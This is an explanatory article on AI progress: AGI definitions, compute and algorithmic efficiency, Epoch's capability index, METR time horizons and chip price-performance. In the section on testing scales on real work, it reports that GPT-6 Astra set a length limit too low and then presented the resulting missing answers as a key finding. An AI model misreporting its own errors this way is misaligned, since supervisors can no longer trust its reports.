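# The pace of AI progress and whether AGI gets easier to build each decade

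## What it means to say that AGI gets easier to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Several large companies are trying to build one, and people have been forecasting its arrival for decades. Many forecasters assume that AGI gets easier to build as time passes. A dollar buys more computation than it used to, researchers keep finding methods that need less computation for the same result, and developers gather or generate more training data. On this view, if these trends continue long enough, a company, and later a university lab, will be able to afford a system that no government could have paid for in 1990.

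The assumption that AGI gets easier to build each decade, stated that loosely, combines several claims. Some are close to trivial and others have not been established, but people often cite evidence for the trivial ones as if it supported the rest.

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Training runs a model on a great deal of data and adjusts its parameters so that its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both take computation, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year,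 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need over 300 years for that, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once and why training is so expensive.

### What counts as AGI

Whether AGI gets easier to build can only be judged against a fixed definition of AGI, and people use many different ones. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system confined to a screen might meet the second definition but not the first, because many paid jobs involve physical work such as lifting, driving or caring for people's bodies.

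Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities by "AGI". Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which almost no human would pass, in which a system is given only what people knew in 1911 and has to arrive at general relativity.

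*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores AI systems on ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence testing, such as working memory, reasoning and visual processing, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories. The scale leaves out the specialist know-how that employers pay for, so an AI could in principle score 100% and still be a mediocre tax lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against treating the score as a direct predictor of automation.

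The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and practised forecasters, works with a much higher bar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
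- Running it costs no more than five times what the equivalent human labor costs.

A system that beat nearly every accountant, programmer and architect but failed at a fifth of what translators do would not qualify. Neither would one that could do everything but cost a hundred times a human worker's salary. Even this careful definition has a footnote that gives a different one, a commercial system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's version requires the system to outperform better workers but is less strict about which tasks it must do well.

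The largest surveys of AI researchers use other wordings. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded work where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, and both were about feasibility, not adoption. "Every task" seems to include robotics, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes, whereas LEAP excludes physical work.

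The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of full automation of labor only by 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates differ. The framing may be responsible. The labor question followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also not think of the two as the same event. Either way, the wording changed the forecast by about seventy years, so a date for AGI is of little use without the question that produced it.

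Because the term is so loosely defined, people can also announce that AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked if this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

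Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models, according to *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026). He separates generality from level of ability, so he considers those early models general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow even though it is superhuman.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of AGI definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a ladder of capability levels, on the kind of test battery that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it remained undecided pending evidence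 that machines replace labor. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration of how the answer depends on the definition than a measurement.

Some researchers want to abandon the term AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort its definitions by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks counts. They find every popular definition inconsistent, infeasible or impossible to assess, and propose a different goal.

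A claim about cost requires less, since any reasonable definition of AGI will do if it stays fixed. LEAP's definition is fairly stable because it compares machines with people as they performed in 2025. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is less stable. Once machines do a task cheaply, the task stops commanding much money, and other tasks come to make up "most economically valuable work". Cost also depends on whether AGI must already be able to do each job or only be able to learn it. A system that learns each job after release might need less training beforehand and more computation while working, so two people could agree about every trend in hardware and still disagree about whether AGI is getting cheap to train.

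### Three meanings of "easier"

Even if the standard for AGI stays fixed, "easier" can mean that the same capability costs less to produce than before, that more groups could produce it because the necessary money and skill are now within their reach, or that the next advance at the frontier takes less effort than the last. People switch between these meanings in conversation, but in practice one can be true when another is not.

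An existing AI capability can become easier to reproduce even as the next one takes far more money to reach. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the compute. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. But in 2023 OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, about twenty times the estimate for GPT-3.

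OpenAI spent more on GPT-4 than on GPT-3, so a fall in the cost of building the same system doesn't imply that the next one will cost less. The increase isn't a clean test of whether advances are getting harder, because GPT-4 was a large step up from GPT-3, and OpenAI may have spent more partly because it could raise more.

The two trends have a common cause, which Pilz and colleagues set out in a simple model. Better hardware or algorithms reduce the investment needed for a given performance (the access effect) and raise the performance available for a given investment (the performance effect). An ability that nobody can yet afford comes within reach of the biggest spender after one round of improvements, a mid-sized company after another, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender has used the same improvements to get well past that ability, and further still if its budget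 has grown. Budgets did grow, with AI companies' investment rising thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Smaller developers catch up only where performance has a ceiling. For example, classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can improve them very little.

AGI with a fixed definition is an X in this sense. If the model is right, a falling cost would first let whoever spends the most build AGI, and everyone else would have to wait for the cost to fall further.

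Who can build or use a model also depends on more than the cost of training it. A cheaper training run still needs people who can keep many chips working together, and some of the know-how is held by companies that don't publish it. People can also get a model's capabilities without building anything, by paying to query it or downloading its parameters.

### When AGI becomes affordable

Falling cost is the meaning that forecasters can most easily put into symbols. Let *B* be the budget, in dollars, that somebody will spend on a training run. Let *P* be price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency: if current methods need a tenth of the compute that the methods of some reference year needed, *A* is 10. And let *R* be the compute that AGI would take with the methods of the reference year. AGI is affordable when

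*B* × *P* × *A* ≥ *R*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer spends a billion dollars on a training run at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have become ten times as efficient since the reference year, the run achieves as much as 10²⁷ FLOP would have with that year's methods, which is enough if *R* is 10²⁷ or less. Forecasters call the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

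Pilz and colleagues write the chain more generally, with one function that turns investment into compute and another that turns compute into performance. Both functions improve with time. Plain multiplication also assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which may well be false.

Rearranging the inequality gives the cost of the cheapest sufficient training run, which is *R* / (*P* × *A*) dollars. In the cost sense, AGI gets easier to build if this cost falls. A larger budget also brings the date forward, but it doesn't lower this cost. The inequality covers only training. LEAP's definition also requires inference to cost less than five times the human cost, and the cost of inference has its own trend.

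The full claim rests on five premises:

1. Computation gets cheaper, so *P* rises.
2. Algorithms need less of it, so *A* rises. It has to rise for the abilities that AGI needs, and researchers can only measure it on tasks that existing models already do.
3. Suitable data gets easier to obtain. The inequality leaves data out, and Pilz and colleagues likewise assume that there is enough of it.
4. *R* is finite, and methods that people can actually find will reach it.
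5. For a date, forecasters must also know *R* and the future growth rates of *B*, *P* and *A*.

A forecaster who accepts the first four premises can say that AGI will be built eventually, provided that growth continues for long enough. But *P* × *A* could keep rising and still fall short if its growth slowed too quickly. If it improved by 50% in one year, 25% in the next, 12.5% in the one after and so on, it would rise forever and never reach 2.4 times its starting value.

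The best evidence for premise 4 is the human brain. Brains achieve general intelligence with a finite amount of matter and energy, and evolution produced them through a search that involved no understanding. This makes it hard to believe that *R* is infinite for every method. It doesn't establish whether researchers will find a method whose *R* is low enough to be practical, and estimates of *R* differ by many orders of magnitude.

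That uncertainty matters less the faster effective compute grows, as long as the growth continues. If effective compute is *E* today and multiplies by *g* every year, the wait is log(*R*/*E*) / log(*g*) years. Suppose *R* is known only to within a factor of a million. The wait is then uncertain by six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, by about thirteen years if it grows threefold, and by about thirty-four if it grows 1.5-fold.

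### Knowing the direction but not the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, has a half-joking version of the claim called Moore's Law of Mad Science, after Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. In his 2021 wording, every eighteen months "the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by 1 point". He had used the phrase in print by 2008, but the reasoning is older. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated a graph of computing power and concluded that machines would match human intelligence around 2010.

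Yudkowsky brings up his law mainly as a warning against forecasts like Moravec's. If the law were exactly true, people would know that the danger was growing, but they couldn't calculate when the minimum IQ would drop far enough for disaster, because nobody knows what it is today.

He thinks AGI is in the same position. Its timing depends on how much computing power is available over time (*P*), how fast knowledge of cognition and algorithms advances (*A*), and how much computing power AGI requires at any given level of that knowledge (*R*). Moravec had a decent graph of the available computing power, but he had little information about the growth of knowledge and almost none about the requirement. Yudkowsky thinks ignorance of any one factor is enough to invalidate the forecast.

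This seems right as a criticism of anyone who names a year, but it's less convincing as a case for having no forecast at all. Someone who can bound *R* within a very wide range, and who has some measurements of *A*, can assign probabilities to a wide range of dates. The catch in premise 2 would support Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion, though. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency on tasks like image recognition, where they can compare an old method and a new one at the same score. No such comparison exists for AGI, and forecasters might learn little about progress on the missing abilities from progress on the measurable tasks.

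### The weakest version and its exceptions

The weakest version of the claim, which gives no date or rate of change, is that AGI at least doesn't get harder to build. The cost of building something is the cost of the cheapest known method. People rarely lose methods once they have published them, so the set of known methods only grows, and adding a method can't raise the cost of the cheapest one. If a dollar buys at least as much computation as before, the cheapest known way to build AGI can't have become more expensive.

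The argument holds up, but it shows very little, because it would still hold if the cost of building AGI stayed flat for a century. It also has exceptions, because it assumes that hardware prices, data and permission never get worse.

Computation can become more expensive from one year to the next. If a few very rich buyers want more chips than factories can make, everyone else pays more to use the same method. A war or a factory closure could have the same effect.

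A published method may rely on text that anybody could once collect. If the owners of that text close it off or sell it to a single developer, others can still read the method but can't get the data it needs. Pilz and colleagues note that concentrating data in one company's hands this way could shift the competitive advantage considerably.

When a company keeps its methods secret, the lowest cost at which an outsider could build AGI stops falling or falls more slowly, but it doesn't rise. The company's own costs continue to fall. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods, unlike published ones, can also be lost if a company closes and nobody wrote them down.

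Legal limits are the most direct exception. A government can restrict who may buy advanced chips, or require a licence for training runs above some size. A builder who obeys the law then couldn't use the cheapest method, even though it would be as well known and as cheap as before.

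## How fast AI capabilities are growing

Nobody knows how much computation AGI would take, so researchers can't observe its cost falling. They can measure how quickly existing models improve, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to every model and score the same way.

Raw benchmark scores are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. In data compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 62% to 87% between September 2024 and August 2025. Over the same period, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 25%. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points. Measured by correct answers, progress was much faster on FrontierMath, where the best model solved about twelve times as many problems as before. Measured by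 errors, progress was faster on GPQA Diamond, where errors fell by more than half, compared with about a quarter on FrontierMath. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so gains on any benchmark must eventually slow, even if models keep improving.

Saying that AI progress is fast or has sped up requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale, because every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. Two attempts at a scale still dominate discussion of pace. One combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the other measures tasks by how long they take people.

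### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score. Models from different years are hard to compare because they rarely take the same tests. Even if they did, the results would be uninformative, since old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones.

Epoch gets around this with item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who answered different questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematical ability. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

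σ(*a*ⱼ × (*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks, and researchers also use it to estimate algorithmic efficiency.

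A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, adjusting them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Suppose, for simplicity, that *a* is 1 everywhere. An old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark, which puts its ability 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88%, which puts it 2 units above, so it is 3 units better than the old one. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the latest one 73%, a difference of 2 units. The latest model is therefore 5 units better than the old one, even though the two have no benchmark in common. This method works only if enough intermediate models have scores on both benchmarks, and if a single number can describe what both benchmarks test.

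The formula determines only the differences between models. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Epoch therefore sets the published scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and has no other natural meaning.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. When the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026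 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162, whereas the non-reasoning line would have reached about 144 if it had continued.

Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of 159 to 166. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores less than a point lower and has nearly the same interval, so the index can't show which is better, though the overall trend is much more certain than the ranking of the top models.

Epoch fitted these lines to scores it downloaded on September 1, 2026, so later models are a fair test of them. The newer line reaches 166 by late September, the month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also gives Astra a score of 166. Epoch's newsletter of November 11 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record, and Epoch soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The line was at 168 by then, with a 90% prediction interval of about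 164 to 174 for the next record-setter, so Fable 5.2 was at the very top of the range.

This looks like a further acceleration, but Epoch also switched to a Bayesian method in November. This method starts from a range of plausible values for every ability and difficulty, called a prior, and uses the benchmark results to narrow it. The score of a model with few results therefore stays closer to what the prior implies. That month, Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 169, three points above Lee's. The new method may explain the difference, or Epoch may have added benchmark results. If the other leading models moved up by as much, Fable 5.2's score would be about 171 on the same basis as Lee's figures, which is ahead of the trend but well inside the interval.

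Lee also scores mathematics and software engineering separately, which changes the order of the models. GPT-6 Astra gets a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 gets 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is as large as five months of progress at the frontier, but the overall index doesn't show it because it averages the scores.

### METR's time horizon

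METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and then looks for the task length at which a model starts to fail.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful completion times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it run programs and use tools, then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve relating the agent's probability of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which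 the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where it crosses 80%, is always shorter.

A model's time horizon is shorter at higher success rates, and how much shorter depends on how steeply its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of four hours and odds of success that halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds would be even at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at one hour, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. Its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

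A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are closer to new freelancers than to employees who already know the project, so METR's two-hour task might take such an employee much less time.

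METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a suite enlarged to 228 tasks. The table shows some of these horizons alongside the models' ECI scores. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is the approximate figure Cotra cites in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
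| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours | |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes. That is a factor of 91, or about 6.5 doublings (log₂ 91 ≈ 6.5). The two models were released 986 days apart, so the horizon doubled about every 151 days.

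METR fits a line through all the record-setting models since 2023 and estimates that their time horizon doubles every 131 days. The estimate is 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, these differences compound. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, compared with about 7 at 131 days and about 17 at 89 days.

Estimates of the doubling time are less sensitive to measurement error than estimates of the horizons. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were at the bottom of its interval, the calculation above would give a doubling time of 176 days, and at the top it would give 128. So a fourfold uncertainty about the model's horizon makes only a modest difference to the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by allowing for errors in the human times, such as those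 caused by METR leaving out failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 went down and those for recent models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

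A more serious problem is that models are becoming too capable for the suite to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the other 26. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly based on information from Anthropic.

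*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents an updated evaluation with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

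### Did progress speed up after 2024?

Both scales appear to show an acceleration. Epoch AI tested this more carefully in April 2026, using the ECI, METR's horizons (as logarithms), the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the models released up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

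Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions overall on every measure except WeirdML. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't show its exact shape. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

WeirdML, the exception, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a kind of setting developers haven't concentrated on. The other measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reasoning models owe much of their strength to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs and is easiest to apply where checking is automatic. So perhaps developers found a method that works especially well on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks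 contain, and AI progress in general didn't speed up. Epoch raises this possibility, and also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

Some of the acceleration could also come from the scale used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models' horizons rose through most of the 2-to-30-minute range during 2024 and early 2025, when the trend seemed to steepen.

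This can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and less than a year later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every 97 days.

The two scales also agree. In the table, GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are 29 ECI points apart, and the horizon doubled 7.7 times over the same span, so one doubling corresponds to just under 4 points. At ECI's growth rate of 14 points a year, the horizon should double about every 98 days, which is close to METR's recent figures. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both scales rely heavily on software tasks and would still agree if reinforcement learning raised scores mainly on checkable work.

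There may have been a second acceleration. In autumn 2026 METR assessed, with unusual access, how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

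Public scores fit the finding reasonably well. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. Part of the faster growth was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 and Fable 5 took the lead. Across all companies, no second acceleration was visible by August. In the middle of that month, the best score in Epoch AI's data was still Fable 5's 162, two points below the 14-point line. The case for a second, industry-wide acceleration in the ECI therefore rests mostly on the November models, whose scores came out just as the method changed.

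The 2024 speed-up in AI progress looks real for software and mathematics, where measures that use different units show it. There is much less evidence either way for other cognitive work.

### Testing the scales on real work

Most definitions of AGI require it to do ordinary jobs, so a scale that tracks progress towards AGI should predict how well models do them. Epoch gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the criteria for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

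Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. In its write-up, it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. This second mistake would worry a supervisor more than the first, which a junior researcher could easily make.

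In November, Epoch published a new round of tests on six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center.

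GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the ECI rates them roughly level. One unusual employer's tasks can't show which model is better in general, but the gap shows that two models with nearly the same ECI score can differ a lot in usefulness.

METR's scale has a similar problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data from OpenAI and Google about AI use in their own research. Because METR's suite can't measure the newest models reliably, some people infer those models' horizons from ECI scores. At 80% success, these inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, since METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. If horizons double every 98 days, a constant 33-fold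 gap would mean a delay of only about sixteen months. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would be a much bigger problem for forecasters who extend the benchmark trend to a date for AGI.

These are reasons not to treat either scale as a measure of generality. LEAP's definition of AGI, for instance, covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so whether a model qualifies depends on its weakest abilities, which may barely improve while its average score keeps rising.

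The weak spots have been improving too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional did. When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. Part of the rise came from better software around the models, which would also benefit customers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, and finds them harder to describe as a result.

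Epoch's tests partly support the reply. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Staff still do the other tasks themselves, because when AI's work meets 82% of the criteria, someone has to find and fix the rest.

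## The price and quantity of computing power

AI models have improved quickly partly because developers use far more computation to train them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Computation has become cheaper, as the first premise holds, but most of this growth comes from companies spending more money.

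### What a dollar buys

Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, is easy to confuse with several other measures of chip progress. Those measures improve at different rates and sometimes move in the opposite direction.

Moore's law concerns transistor density, the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Engineers have also made AI chips faster by other means, such as circuits specialised for the arithmetic that models need. Faster chips tend to cost more, so price-performance can improve less than speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares two flagship Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The H100 cost $34,000, six times the P100's $5,700, but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it must be about a hundred times as fast.

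Energy efficiency is computation per watt of electrical power. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. This gain has a limited effect on cost because a data centre costs far more to build than to run for a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Energy efficiency has more effect on how many chips a site can power.

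The rental price is what a cloud company charges for an hour's use of a chip, and it depends on how scarce chips are. The purchase price of an H100 fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which means a dollar bought about 23% less computation on the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the rental price matters more to them than the purchase price, although long contracts may protect them from sudden increases.

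The likely cause was that demand was growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold.

### How fast price-performance improves

To measure purchase prices, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, this performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

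Price-performance grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year.

Longer records show slower growth. Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. It uses another estimate, 35% a year with an interval of 25% to 47%, to work out how long training runs should last. Chips may now be improving faster than they used to, but the 49% figure covers only three years, starting with a flat stretch and ending just after a big step up. The slower rate is therefore probably a safer guide to the next decade. Over ten years, 35% annual growth multiplies performance per dollar by 20, and 49% multiplies it by 54.

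Either way, premise 1 is true over a decade. But a factor of 20 or 54 is between one and two orders of magnitude, and estimates of the computation AGI would need differ by many more.

US export controls have kept some buyers from benefiting fully from the falling price of computation. Among the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. The H20, which Nvidia sold in China while the controls kept its better chips out, offered only about a third as much as the H100. On paper, a buyer limited to the H20 therefore paid about seven times as much for the same amount of computation as a buyer of the GB300.

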